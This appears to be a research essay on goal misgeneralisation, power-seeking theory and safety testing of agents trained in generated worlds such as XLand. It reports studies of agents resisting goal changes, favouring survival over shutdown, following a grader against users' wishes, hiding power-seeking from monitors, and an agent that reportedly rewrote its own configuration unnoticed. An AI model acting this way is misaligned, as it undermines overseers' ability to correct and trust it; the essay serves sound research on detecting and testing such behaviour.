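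When 1% of the levels in Cheese in the Corner were separating levels, domain randomisation failed and every regret-based method succeeded. The regret-based methods identified these rare levels and trained on them much more often than they would have by chance. ACCEL with the oracle was the most reliable, and performed well in all three games at every nonzero share of separating levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

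Each weaker combination also failed when the share of separating levels in the original mix fell below some threshold. Level replay can't store a separating level until the random generator produces one. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls but could not turn an ordinary level into a separating one. When edits could do this, ACCEL kept agents from learning the wrong goal even with no separating levels in the original mix.

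The worst result came from Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the practical estimate of regret did worse than domain randomisation. Suppose the best possible return on a level with many keys is 2.5, and the mouse averages 1.5 because it gathers spare keys first, so the true regret is 1.0. Chests are rare on these levels, so the mouse seldom gets a high return by luck. If its highest return so far is 1.6, the estimate is only 0.1, and the level looks hardly worth storing. ACCEL then filled its store with other levels, and editing them seems to have made the bias worse.

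This is good evidence that searching for high-regret levels can find counterexamples that random sampling makes little use of. However, the evidence comes from small grids where the researchers knew the proxy and built the levels around it. In Cheese on a Dish, they gave the network six copies of the dish's position to encourage it to chase the dish. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call for regret-based methods that converge more reliably, and cite Monette and colleagues' 2025 optimisation framework for environment design.

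### When the highest-regret levels have nothing to teach

High regret can also mean that the agent lacks information. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze with the goal at the end of one arm and no clue as to which. The reward is 1 for choosing the correct arm and −1 for choosing the wrong one. An agent that guesses averages 0, while a policy that happened to choose the correct arm would get 1, so the regret is 1 and practice can't lower it. If the reward in ordinary mazes is at most 0.9, their regret is never higher than 0.9. An adversary that maximises regret will therefore keep choosing T-mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve ordinary ones. The paper calls this *regret stagnation*.

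One demonstration used a game with 64 levers, only one of them correct. Pulling the correct lever gives a reward of 1, and pulling any other gives a penalty of 1. The agent can see which lever is correct on some levels but not on others, where the rewards and penalties are ten times larger. Guessing on a level with a hidden answer has an average regret of about 19.7, while even the worst choice on a level with a visible answer has a regret of only 2. Level replay with exact regret therefore trained the agent almost entirely on levels with hidden answers, and the agent failed even when it could see the correct lever.

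The proposed remedy, an algorithm called ReMiDi, works in rounds. In each round, the agent trains for a fixed time on levels chosen by a regret-maximising adversary. ReMiDi then freezes the agent's behaviour in the situations that arose on those levels, sets aside those levels and any others that look the same to the agent, and starts again on the rest. Each round keeps the worst-case guarantee from the previous one and can only lower the worst regret on the remaining levels. In the lever game, ReMiDi's agent was always right when the answer was visible and performed at chance when it was hidden, which is the best any agent could do. In a simulated running task, a two-legged robot called Walker scored 344 with ReMiDi and 126 with level replay.

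Stagnation matters for learned goals because it can keep the separating levels out of training. If ordinary mazes include some where a follower fails, its regret there is 0.9, which is still below its regret on the T-mazes, so a minimax-regret policy can be a follower. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' guarantee allows for this, because when the agent can't see the whole level, the limit on its loss in deployment rises from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon+g$, where $g$ is the smallest achievable worst-case regret minus the smallest achievable regret on the deployment levels. Here $g$ is 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest solving this with a refinement like that of Beukman and colleagues.

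Beukman and colleagues designed their experiments to show stagnation, and say that it has not been a major problem in most earlier benchmarks. One reason is that crude estimates of regret partly hide it. For example, if an agent has never earned more than its average on a level, the estimate is 0 however high the true regret is. Better estimates would have prevented ACCEL's failure in Keys and Chests, but they could also make stagnation more common. ReMiDi requires knowing which situations can arise on which levels, which is hard to work out in a complicated world.

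### XLand, Genie and the levels nobody can generate

XLand meets some of the conditions for the guarantee. It computes reward from the true state of the world, so the reward is as correct on a separating level as on any other. Co-players have their own goals, so in many worlds a co-player probably walks away from the purple sphere. But the agent sees only a first-person view and doesn't know the co-player's goal, so at best the weaker form of the guarantee applies. And the agents can't learn about inescapable pits from any selection of XLand's worlds, because the generator never makes such pits.

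XLand's filter also selects tasks the agent seems able to learn from, rather than tasks with high regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that researchers had not studied selection by learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralisation. Such selection could plausibly make the problem worse. If the agent has learned only to follow its co-player, it earns nothing in a world where the co-player walks to the yellow cube. Random play earns nothing either, so the filter rejects the task as too hard. A regret-maximising adversary would keep the task, because an agent that looked for the sphere would do well. If the agent prefers to follow but starts searching when following fails, it earns some reward, and the filter can keep the task. The filter may therefore help correct a weak habit of following, but remove the tasks that could correct a strong one.

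The Adaptive Agent's curriculum, which favours tasks where the agent predicts its return badly, should do better at first. A follower expects reward at the end of the walk but finds a yellow cube, so its prediction error is large. The error shrinks once the agent learns to predict its own failure, even though its regret is as high as before.

Learned worlds make it easier to generate separating levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues list models such as Genie among the ways to train in a very wide range of situations, and a line of text could send the other player to the cube in a hospital or a car park. The other two conditions are harder to meet. Nobody can calculate the best possible return in a Genie world, so regret has to be estimated from a second agent or from past scores. The reward may come from a model that sometimes misjudges videos, and a search for high regret would tend to find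 these mistakes. If the model wrongly gives the antagonist full marks for standing in front of the sphere, the world appears to have high regret, and the protagonist trains more and more in a world where the reward is wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a flawed reward and goal misgeneralisation can occur together, and here the search for high regret, which is meant to prevent misgeneralisation, would amplify the flaws in the reward.

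If developers can't generate a separating level, they need another source of information about the goal. Shah and colleagues suggest training several models that all fit the data and asking a person whenever they disagree. A follower and a sphere-seeker would disagree as soon as the other player turned towards the cube. This works only if the models include both kinds, and an agent that asks about every disagreement may ask too often to be useful. *CoinRun* describes an agent that kept learning, without reward, on levels with moved coins. It turned back for a coin where the standard agent stayed stuck, but it still had to see the new levels first.

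## Whether training on many goals teaches agents to seek control

An agent that trains on thousands of goals, with little practice at each, mostly practises whatever helps with many of them. Holding a purple sphere and standing near a yellow cube are different goals, but both are easier for an agent that can move freely, has objects within reach and has no rival in the way. The agent could come to pursue these advantages for their own sake, which would be a form of goal misgeneralisation. Adding more goals might not prevent this, because the new goals would reward the same habits.

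In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue a few things, such as survival and resources, because these help with a wide range of final goals. This *instrumental convergence thesis* is the best-known form of the general idea. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of it for agents that act optimally.

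### POWER and the case of two doors

Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The POWER of a state $s$ is

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\bigl[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\bigr]$$

Here $R$ is a reward function drawn from a distribution $\mathcal D$, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the best discounted return any policy can get from $s$ under $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't control which state it is already in. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1.

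Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to end state A. The right door leads to a hall, from which the agent can reach end state B or C. The agent stays forever in whichever end state it reaches, and cares only about its long-run average reward. The rewards of A, B and C are independent draws from one continuous distribution. Each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so going right is optimal with probability 2/3.

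If the distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, the POWER of A is 1/2, the average of one draw. The POWER of the hall is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. This equals the probability above only by coincidence, because another distribution would change the POWER values but not the probability.

The theorem doesn't need random rewards. Any three different rewards, say 1, 2 and 3, can be assigned to the end states in six ways. The highest goes to A in two of them and to B or C in four. The theorem uses "most" in this sense, counting the permutations of a reward function. Whenever a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of A and B makes right better, so right is better in at least as many permutations as left.

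In general, Turner and colleagues require that the long-run outcomes available through one choice include a relabelled copy of those available through the other, and that neither set overlaps with the remaining outcomes. For agents that maximise average reward, at least as many permutations then favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Another of their results covers every discount factor but needs a stricter symmetry.

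Shutdown is a single end state, so if staying switched on leads to 999 others, and all the rewards are again independent draws, shutdown is optimal only 1 time in 1,000. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man, where a ghost can end the game at once but a surviving player can reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to stay alive, even though most of them are very different from Pac-Man's score.

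Seeking POWER isn't always optimal. In one of the paper's examples, the first of two routes can lead to three end states and has a POWER of 3/4, while the second can lead to only two of those states and has a POWER of 2/3. The second route is still optimal with probability 2/3, because the first takes longer to reach either of those two states.

### What changes when the agent can read its goal

XLand's goals nearly have the required symmetry. If "hold the purple sphere" is a possible goal, so are "hold the yellow sphere" and "hold the black sphere". Stooke and colleagues assume that an object's colour has a negligible effect on difficulty, and their software can make a new game by recolouring the objects in an old one. Suppose a purple sphere is behind the left door, a yellow and a black one are behind the right door, and the agent can't go back after choosing. The right door is best for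 two of the three goals. The theorem counts all permutations, but the swapping argument also works for a smaller set of goals, as long as each swap produces another goal in the set.

Even so, training wouldn't teach the agent always to go right, because the agent can read its goal. Always going right succeeds in two thirds of the episodes, while going left for the purple sphere and right for the others succeeds in all of them. A preference for more options helps only when the agent can't tell which room contains its sphere. If it knows only that one room has two spheres and the other has one, the room with two is more likely to contain the sphere it needs, whatever its colour. XLand agents have a first-person view, so they probably face such choices often. Going where there are more objects is then a sensible way to search, but only until the agent sees the right sphere.

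XLand also keeps the same goal for the whole episode, so the agent gets no reward for keeping a yellow sphere handy in case the goal changes. When Stooke and colleagues changed the goal partway through 500 test tasks, the agent did almost as well as one that started afresh with the new goal, even though it hadn't been trained to prepare for a switch. During SIMA 2's practice, however, the task setter can change the instruction partway through. An agent that regularly gets new instructions in a survival game has a reason to hold on to tools and materials it doesn't need yet.

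XLand has no resource that, like money, helps with almost any goal. Each goal mentions only a few objects, so collecting black cubes is useless to an agent that needs a purple sphere. Information about the world and freedom from interference are more widely useful. The closest equivalent to shutdown is being tagged by another player's gadget, which only briefly takes the agent out of play.

### Are trained agents enough like optimal ones?

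Turner and colleagues warned that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. But they expected the main conclusions to generalise, and conjectured that optimal agents that value the future highly tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Turner later became more cautious. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human override of AI systems, cites his argument that trained policies do not optimise reward. Training may instead produce a collection of habits that are not aimed at reward itself. If so, we may learn little about a trained network from a theorem about the best action for its reward function.

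One reply is to drop the assumption of optimality. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) accept that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal, and consider decision-makers ranging from optimal to random. They rely instead on *retargetability*, which means roughly that changing some setting of the decision-maker redirects it to a different outcome. If the settings that send an agent to A can be altered just as easily to send it to B or C, most settings send it through the door that leads to B and C, even if it often chooses badly. This covers many more agents, but the result is still about most possible settings, and developers don't choose settings at random.

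In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed that an agent learns some goal consistent with its training rewards, and showed that under certain conditions it is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their result fits the problem of learned goals better than a theorem about the training reward. But *The Veto Variable* points out that such a result replaces one idealisation with another, because it still assumes that the agent has a goal and reasons from it.

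The amount of training may also affect how far Turner's caution holds. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied language models trained by reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned models on invented documents to make them believe that the grader rewarded behaviour that conflicted with what users or developers wanted, then measured how often the models did what they believed the grader rewarded. The models did so more often as reinforcement learning progressed. In a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that the researchers had trained to exploit its reward, the average shift in the grader's favour was 86%, compared with 33% in the unmodified model.

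The results make it harder to assume that trained agents never aim at reward, and an agent that does is closer to the agent in the theorem. But pleasing a grader is not the same as seeking power, and the results are about language models, whereas XLand's policies can't observe their reward.

### The philosophical objections

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates the claim that power would help agents achieve many different goals from the claim that agents will in fact pursue power. Bostrom's thesis combines the two. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The argument for catastrophe also requires that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

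He also questions the theorem's counting of states. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either developers then have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

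A partial answer is to count only differences that matter to the goals. XLand's goals, for example, distinguish floor colours but not individual spots on a floor, so a huge yellow floor doesn't offer more ways to satisfy them just because it has more places to stand. The number of goals that favour each choice then depends on the task generator, not on how someone divides the world into states.

Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them. A person who helps an old lady across the street could in theory have had values that favoured robbing her, but it doesn't follow that this nearly happened. The objection is weaker for the goals agents are given in XLand, because the software assigns recoloured versions of the same goal. It is no weaker for the goals agents learn, because the theorem doesn't show that an agent told to hold the purple sphere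 is about as likely to learn one permuted goal as another.

Thorstad further argues that goals are less likely to misgeneralise as systems become more capable and train in more varied environments. The CoinRun experiments give reason to doubt this, since training on thousands of levels didn't prevent misgeneralisation when the coin was in the same place in all of them. He also points to language models' understanding of morality, noting that GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. This argument doesn't apply to XLand's agents, which have no comparable training on human writing, and a good answer in a conversation is limited evidence of what a model would do as an agent.

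He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who agrees that agents may favour keeping options open but doubts that disempowering people would achieve this, partly because the agent would have fewer others to interact with. Whether it would depends on the agent's goals. Removing the only other player makes any goal that requires that player's help impossible, but makes it easier to hold a sphere that both players want.

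*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a "kernel of truth" in instrumental convergence, without endorsing the whole case for catastrophe. It argues that the idea predicts behaviour better when agents could gain absolute or near-absolute power. An XLand agent can at most control a hilltop or a few objects for two minutes. So if XLand agents show no general drive for power, that is weak evidence about agents with larger opportunities.

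### Tagging, stealing and standing still

Competitive skill can look like a desire for control. To tell them apart, a tester can check whether the agent keeps behaving this way when its stated goal doesn't call for it, especially when doing so lowers its reward.

Stooke and colleagues' agents tagged players who were holding an object relevant to the agents' own goal. An agent often needs that object and can't predict whether the other player will keep it, so tagging is a quick way to free it. This selectivity suggests a learned tactic more than a general tendency to remove rivals. Counting how often the agents tagged players holding irrelevant objects would help distinguish the two.

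The final agent behaved similarly in King of the Hill, where it pushed its co-player away from the top. Its goal was to be the only player there, so it had to keep the other one off. Its behaviour in a version of rock-paper-scissors with coloured spheres is harder to interpret. The co-player wanted only the yellow sphere, and the agent could have earned reward by picking up the purple one, but it stole the yellow sphere and held on to it. The agent may prefer taking things from a rival, or it may have failed to work out the rules.

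Other results count against a general drive to seek control. In one task, the agent had to keep a sphere from rolling down a slope without holding it. It often trapped the sphere between its body and a wall, then stood still for the rest of the episode. An agent that valued control over objects might have tried to gain more of it.

The agent was also poor at controlling other players. In one task, it had to lead a co-player to a particular floor, and the co-player would follow wherever it went. Training on hundreds of thousands of other games hadn't taught the agent to do this, and it never succeeded. After 30 minutes of further training on an easy version of the task, where the reward required steering the other player, it succeeded consistently.

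### The Chicken game

Stooke and colleagues also examined how behaviour towards other players changed during training. They saved a checkpoint of the final generation's agent every 10 billion steps, 13 in total, and played each one against all 13 for 1,000 episodes per pairing. The agent had never trained with any of these checkpoints.

In Chicken, each player can cooperate or try to dominate, and both do badly if both try to dominate. In the XLand version, a player dominates by keeping a yellow pyramid in its own view and out of the other's. It cooperates by letting the other see it. Some further conditions concern other objects. The table gives the intended payoffs, with the agent's first:

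| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Agent dominates | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The agent cooperated more with copies of itself as training went on, but it tended to dominate when playing against very early checkpoints. Stooke and colleagues suggest that cooperation may be harder with a weak partner because it requires two capable players.

The first finding is evidence against the simple view that more training makes agents more domineering. The second is more worrying, because an agent that cooperates with equals and dominates the weak could be dangerous to people weaker than itself. But the experiment can't show whether the agent exploited its partner's weakness or just lacked a partner able to cooperate. Pairing it with a slow player programmed to cooperate would help separate these explanations.

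The payoffs are also a problem because they count how many options of a player's goal can be satisfied, while XLand's reward is never more than 1. A player that dominates a cooperator therefore has two ways to earn the reward instead of one, but earns no more per step than a player that cooperates. This makes the temptation to dominate much weaker than in a real game of Chicken, so the rise in cooperation doesn't show that the agent would give up reward to cooperate.

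### The conflict-avoidance game

In the other game, one agent had to put either a purple or a yellow sphere on an orange floor, while its co-player had to put the yellow one on a grey floor. Both spheres were equally far away, so the only apparent reason to choose purple was to avoid conflict with the co-player. Later checkpoints chose purple more often, although this did not necessarily raise their average reward. Early checkpoints that didn't avoid conflict earned less and less as they faced better-trained opponents.

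The paper's appendix describes this experiment as using a single world, but the main text gives 1,000 worlds for each pairing. If there was only one world, a growing preference for purple spheres, or for the side where the purple sphere lay, would look the same as conflict avoidance. The Adaptive Agent's bias towards black cubes or the left shows that such preferences can develop. Repeating the game with the colours and positions swapped would distinguish these explanations.

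### OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents

An earlier experiment shows that competition alone can push agents towards controlling their surroundings. In 2019 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of hiders and seekers in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned reward when all of them were out of sight, the seekers earned it when they could see at least one hider, and neither team earned any for handling objects.

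The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. The seekers then learned to climb in with ramps, so the hiders began to lock the ramps away before the seekers could move. Next, the seekers discovered that they could climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter because of a quirk in the simulated physics. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes in advance. In some versions, the hiders also used faults in the physics to push ramps out of the playing area.

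The hiders learned to lock up everything that moves step by step, each time in response to a particular threat, so this may not show a general drive to control resources. The behaviour also came from a single pair of opposed goals, so training on many goals isn't needed to produce it. XLand's drift towards competitive games and stronger opponents matters because, while varied goals may teach an agent what is generally useful, competition teaches it that it does worse when rivals get those things. Hiders that kept locking boxes in a world without seekers would be better evidence of a general drive.

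The agents in the previous section that lost reward by gathering spare keys and unneeded shields come closer to this. But each trained on a single goal, for which one resource was almost always valuable. Training on many goals could weaken this habit if the goals needed different resources, or strengthen it if one resource helped with nearly all of them.

### Measurements of power-seeking

POWERplay, a set of tools that Edouard Harris developed at Gladstone AI in 2022, measures power-seeking incentives in small grid worlds, including some with several agents. *The Veto Variable* treats this as evidence that power-seeking is measurable. But an incentive is a property of the situation, so measuring it doesn't show that a particular trained agent responds to it.

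Recent experiments on behaviour have mostly used language models. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) had leading models run a Linux system in a sandbox, where they could do no real damage. They checked whether the models acted to preserve themselves, increase their autonomy, acquire resources, change the environment or hide what they were doing. Another language model judged the recordings, and Azarm and Wei used human labels to correct for its bias. The corrected estimates of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5%, depending on the model.

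When Azarm and Wei explicitly prompted models to seek power, the test detected it every time. The low estimates therefore don't come from missing obvious cases, though the test might still miss a model that hides its aims well. Specification gaming and resistance to goal changes were more pronounced than power-seeking. Azarm and Wei count this resistance separately, but a broader definition of power-seeking could include it, since an agent that keeps its current goal is better able to achieve it.

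These models had learned from human writing as well as from reward, so the low rates may not carry over to agents trained mainly by reinforcement learning in generated worlds. An older result suggests that the type of training matters. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites a 2023 finding that, among the language models compared in text-based games, those fine-tuned to maximise the game's reward took the most power-seeking actions. This result doesn't separate skill at the game from a drive for power either, because players score in many games by gaining power.

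*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that penalising power-seeking could teach an agent to seek power discreetly or where nobody is watching, because power-seeking often leads to useful results that earn reward. In XLand, for example, an agent penalised for tagging other players might block a doorway with its body instead. A developer who counted only tags would then wrongly conclude that the agent had stopped interfering with them.

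## Testing behaviour while agents and tasks keep changing

Developers want a behavioural test to reveal what goal an agent is pursuing and whether it will behave the same way next month. A well-built test can help identify the goal, but how long the result stays valid depends on how much the agent and its tasks change afterwards. Simple statistics show how quickly the result can become outdated.

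### What XLand's tests measured

Stooke and colleagues tested their agents on 11,746 generated tasks and 42 handwritten ones, all held out of training. In the generated set, they spread the games evenly across levels of competitiveness and put 12 objects in every world, one for each combination of colour and shape. They warn that an average over many tasks can hide failures on a small part of them, so they reported percentiles instead. But a harmful behaviour that appears in one game out of fifty could leave the 10th percentile score unchanged.

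The researchers wrote the other 42 tasks because it can be hard to tell what challenge a generated task poses. In one, the agent has to put a black sphere on a red floor while a co-player tries to take whatever the agent is holding. In another, three players carry tagging gadgets, and the agent earns reward whenever either of the others isn't touching any floor. An agent that keeps tagging players in this game may just be pursuing its goal, so the task measures skill rather than aggression.

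The case studies are also mainly about skill. In one, the agent improvised a ramp from objects to reach higher ground. In another, it rearranged cubes until they satisfied its goal. The agent never sees its reward, so it must have recognised success from its observations, which is some evidence that it responds to its stated goal. The ramp is harder to interpret. A tester could place the target on the ground in half the runs and on a ledge in the others. If the agent builds ramps only when the target is on the ledge, it is probably building them to reach the target.

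A test of learned goals has to put the stated goal in conflict with a habit that earned reward in training, and neither case study did this.

### Building a probe to separate two goals

Take the agent that may be looking for a purple sphere or may be following the other player. A probe task needs a situation where these goals lead to different actions. Suppose a room has two doors. The sphere is behind one of them, and the other player walks through one of them. Since the Adaptive Agent had an unexplained bias towards either black cubes or the left, the probe should also allow for an agent that simply prefers one side:

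| Version | Sphere | Other player goes | Sphere-seeker | Follower | Agent that prefers the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left | Left | Left | Left | Left |
| B | Left | Right | Left | Right | Left |
| C | Right | Left | Right | Left | Left |
| D | Right | Right | Right | Right | Left |

Versions B and C together distinguish all three agents. Versions A and D test whether the agent can use both doors and pick up the sphere when nothing conflicts. Without them, a tester might mistake a lack of skill for a wrong goal.

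Suppose a seeker and a follower each take the expected door 90% of the time. In version B, going left is then nine times as likely for a seeker as for a follower. If the agent goes left in four runs out of five, the evidence favours the seeker by $9^{4-1}=729$ to 1. Five runs of version B are therefore more informative than 10,000 runs of version A, where the ratio stays at 1 to 1 however many runs the tester does.

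These odds compare only the goals that somebody has thought of. An agent that follows other players only when it can't see the sphere would pass version B if the sphere were visible from the start, so the tester should repeat the probe with the sphere hidden. An agent with memory like the Adaptive Agent's needs several trials per run, because it may not start following other players until a later trial.

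XLand's goal language also lets a tester give the agent the suspected goal openly. The tester runs the same checkpoint in the same world twice, once with the goal "hold the purple sphere" and once with "be near the other player". If the agent behaves the same way in both runs, even though the sphere is in plain view away from the other player, it is probably following the other player in both.

The other probe uses a goal that is always true, such as "see a purple sphere or do not see one". Every policy earns full reward for such a goal, so Stooke and colleagues removed these goals from their evaluation set. They could be useful for testing what goals an agent has learned, because if the agent still follows the other player when this earns no extra reward, it has brought that habit from training. However, XLand's task selection rejects goals that random play can satisfy. The agent has therefore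 had no practice with always-true goals, and odd behaviour might only mean that it is confused.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a more general approach that looks for a reward under which the observed behaviour would be the best choice. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, looking for the behaviour that earns the most under a given reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who published early algorithms for the inverse problem in 2000, pointed out that many rewards fit the same behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour.

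Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Give every state $s$ an arbitrary value $\Phi(s)$, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

$$R'(s,s')=R(s,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

An agent that gains extra reward for approaching the sphere loses it again by walking away. The best policy under $R'$ is also the best under $R$, whatever the layout of the world, so a tester doesn't need to know which of the two reward functions an agent has learned.

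An agent's goal is harder to infer when the tester doesn't know how competent the agent is. If the agent walks to the yellow cube, its goal may be the cube, or it may be the sphere, with the agent bad at telling the two apart. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that any behaviour fits any reward under a suitable assumption about how the agent plans, and that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem. The tester therefore has to measure ability separately, as versions A and D of the probe do.

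The most important ambiguity for safety is between goals that lead to the same behaviour in the worlds where the agent has been observed, but not in others. A world generator helps distinguish these goals. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh proved in 2016 that an observer who can freely choose how the environment responds to an agent's actions can recover its reward as fully as theory allows, with a fairly small number of experiments. Their proof assumes that the agent acts optimally and keeps the same reward throughout, but an agent in open-ended training may do neither.

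Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a related measure in 2024, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. It asks how much better someone could predict the agent's actions by knowing a candidate goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice among $n$ actions, it comes to

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\log_2 p_\beta(a\mid s)-\log_2\tfrac1n\Bigr],\qquad p_\beta(a\mid s)\propto e^{\beta U(s,a)}$$

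Here $U$ is the candidate goal, written as a score for each action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\beta$ is how reliably the agent pursues it. With two doors, the highest possible value is 1 bit. For an agent that always follows the other player, the results depend on how often that player leads it away from the sphere:

| Share of test worlds where the other player goes to the wrong door | Score for "find the sphere" | Score for "follow the player" |
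|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 1% | 0.92 bits | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |
| 50% | 0 bits | 1 bit |

In the training worlds, the follower scores as highly for the sphere as a true seeker would, so the measure can compare goals only if the test contains enough worlds where those goals lead to different behaviour. A team could calculate it for several suspected goals at every checkpoint and watch for a growing gap between the scores, which could help them notice a change before the agent does any damage.

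In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues measured whether language models use their abilities to pursue a given goal. They first tested the necessary skills in separate subtasks, then compared the models' performance on the whole task with what those skills should allow. Most models were not fully goal-directed. This approach separates ability from effort, but a low score doesn't show what else, if anything, a model is pursuing.

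### How much a clean record proves

Suppose reviewers had watched the final XLand agent on all 11,746 test tasks and seen no harmful behaviour. (This is hypothetical, because the tests measured reward.) If harm occurs in a share $p$ of tasks, the chance of a clean record on $n$ independent tasks is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac3n$$

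For 11,746 tasks the bound is 0.026%, which would still allow about 870 harmful episodes over the 3.4 million tasks of a final-generation agent's training.

The tasks were not fully independent either, because they combined 1,678 world-game pairs with the same seven co-players. If harm depends only on the world and the game, the seven runs of each pair repeat one observation, so the effective sample size is 1,678 and the bound is about 0.18%. If harm has a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same pair, the sample is equivalent to about 4,200 independent tasks and the bound is 0.07%.

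If reviewers notice only a share $d$ of harmful episodes, the bound weakens further, to $3/(dn)$. In one study of otherwise successful attempts, automatic judges caught 45% of defects. At that rate, the bound would rise from 0.026% to 0.057%.

All these figures apply to one checkpoint and one mix of tasks. Call the bound on the old mix $b$. Suppose the new mix makes some old tasks up to $w$ times likelier, and a share $\nu$ of its tasks could never have appeared in the old mix. The rate of harm is then at most

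$$w\,b+\nu$$

| Change in the task mix | Bound if all 11,746 tasks are independent | Bound if only the 1,678 pairs are |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.026% | 0.18% |
| Some tasks up to 5 times likelier | 0.13% | 0.9% |
| Some tasks up to 50 times likelier | 1.3% | 8.9% |
| Some tasks up to 5 times likelier, and 2% of tasks entirely new | 2.1% | 2.9% |

In the last row, most of the bound comes from the new tasks. The old test gives no information about them, so the agent could do harm in every one.

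XLand's drift towards competitive games would raise $w$. If the most competitive fifth of the test games made up three fifths of later training, then on average those games would be three times as likely to appear there as in the test, and some would be even more likely. A team can calculate this increase from its logs, but only for the features it thought to record.

Changing the agent weakens the bound more than changing the tasks does. Suppose that at each step, a new checkpoint has a 0.1% chance of acting differently from the old one. Over the 900 steps of an XLand episode, the chance of at least one difference is $1-0.999^{900}$, or 59%. Most of these differences will be trivial, but we can't rule out statistically that they matter, so the bound for the new checkpoint is the old one plus 59 percentage points. That bound is useless, so the new checkpoint needs its own test.

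### Safety certificates that expire

Sheth and colleagues describe safety in open-ended AI as something that has to hold over time. They write $h(A)$ for the harm from an artifact $A$, which here could be a checkpoint, and $M_t$ for what an observer has learned by time $t$. The observer's estimate of the risk from a future artifact is

$$R_t(A_{t'})=\mathbb{E}\bigl[h(A_{t'})\mid M_t\bigr]$$

An artifact is acceptably safe if this is no higher than a threshold $\varepsilon$. A safety certificate fails over time if

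$$\exists\,t<t'<t^*:\quad R_t(A_{t'})\le\varepsilon\ \text{ and }\ R_t(A_{t^*})>\varepsilon$$

The formula describes a case where one future artifact looks safe enough and a later one doesn't. This captures the idea that a certificate shouldn't cover everything that comes afterwards, but it misses the most dangerous case, where a tester expects a later agent to be safe and is wrong. Both estimates use what the observer knows at the same time $t$, so the formula describes a tester who can already estimate in March that June's agent will be too risky, and who could put an expiry date on the certificate. To describe a tester who is wrong about June's agent, the formula would have to compare the March estimate with the estimate of someone who has seen that agent.

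An example from Sheth and colleagues shows how an agent's certificate can become out of date without anyone noticing. The software agent OpenClaw reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. Retesting whenever the weights change would not have caught this, so testers also need to watch the agent's instructions, memory and tools.

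Their proposals, which they present as research directions rather than complete solutions, include *continuous evaluation*, using benchmarks that adapt as the system gains abilities. This is clearly necessary, but if the test changes along with the agent, a new result could be due to either. Saved checkpoints solve this problem. A team can run the old and new agents on both the old and new tasks, as in this invented example:

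| Share of tasks with harmful behaviour | March tasks | April tasks |
|---|---|---|
| March checkpoint | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| April checkpoint | 0.1% | 3% |

The harm comes from the combination of the April agent and the April tasks, so neither rerunning the March tests on the April agent nor trying the March agent on the April tasks would reveal it.

Repeating such tests takes a lot of work, mainly because somebody has to judge the results. The 11,746 two-minute episodes amount to about 390 hours of video for each checkpoint. Sheth and colleagues suggest a hierarchy in which lightweight monitors screen everything and pass suspicious cases to more capable supervisors. If the monitors flag 2% of episodes, people have to watch less than eight hours of video, but they never see what the monitors miss. Frequent testing also gives more chances for false reassurance. A 95% bound can be wrong one time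 in twenty, so a team that tests 100 checkpoints may get up to five wrong bounds on average. To be 95% confident in all 100 bounds at once, it needs about two and a half times as many tasks per checkpoint.

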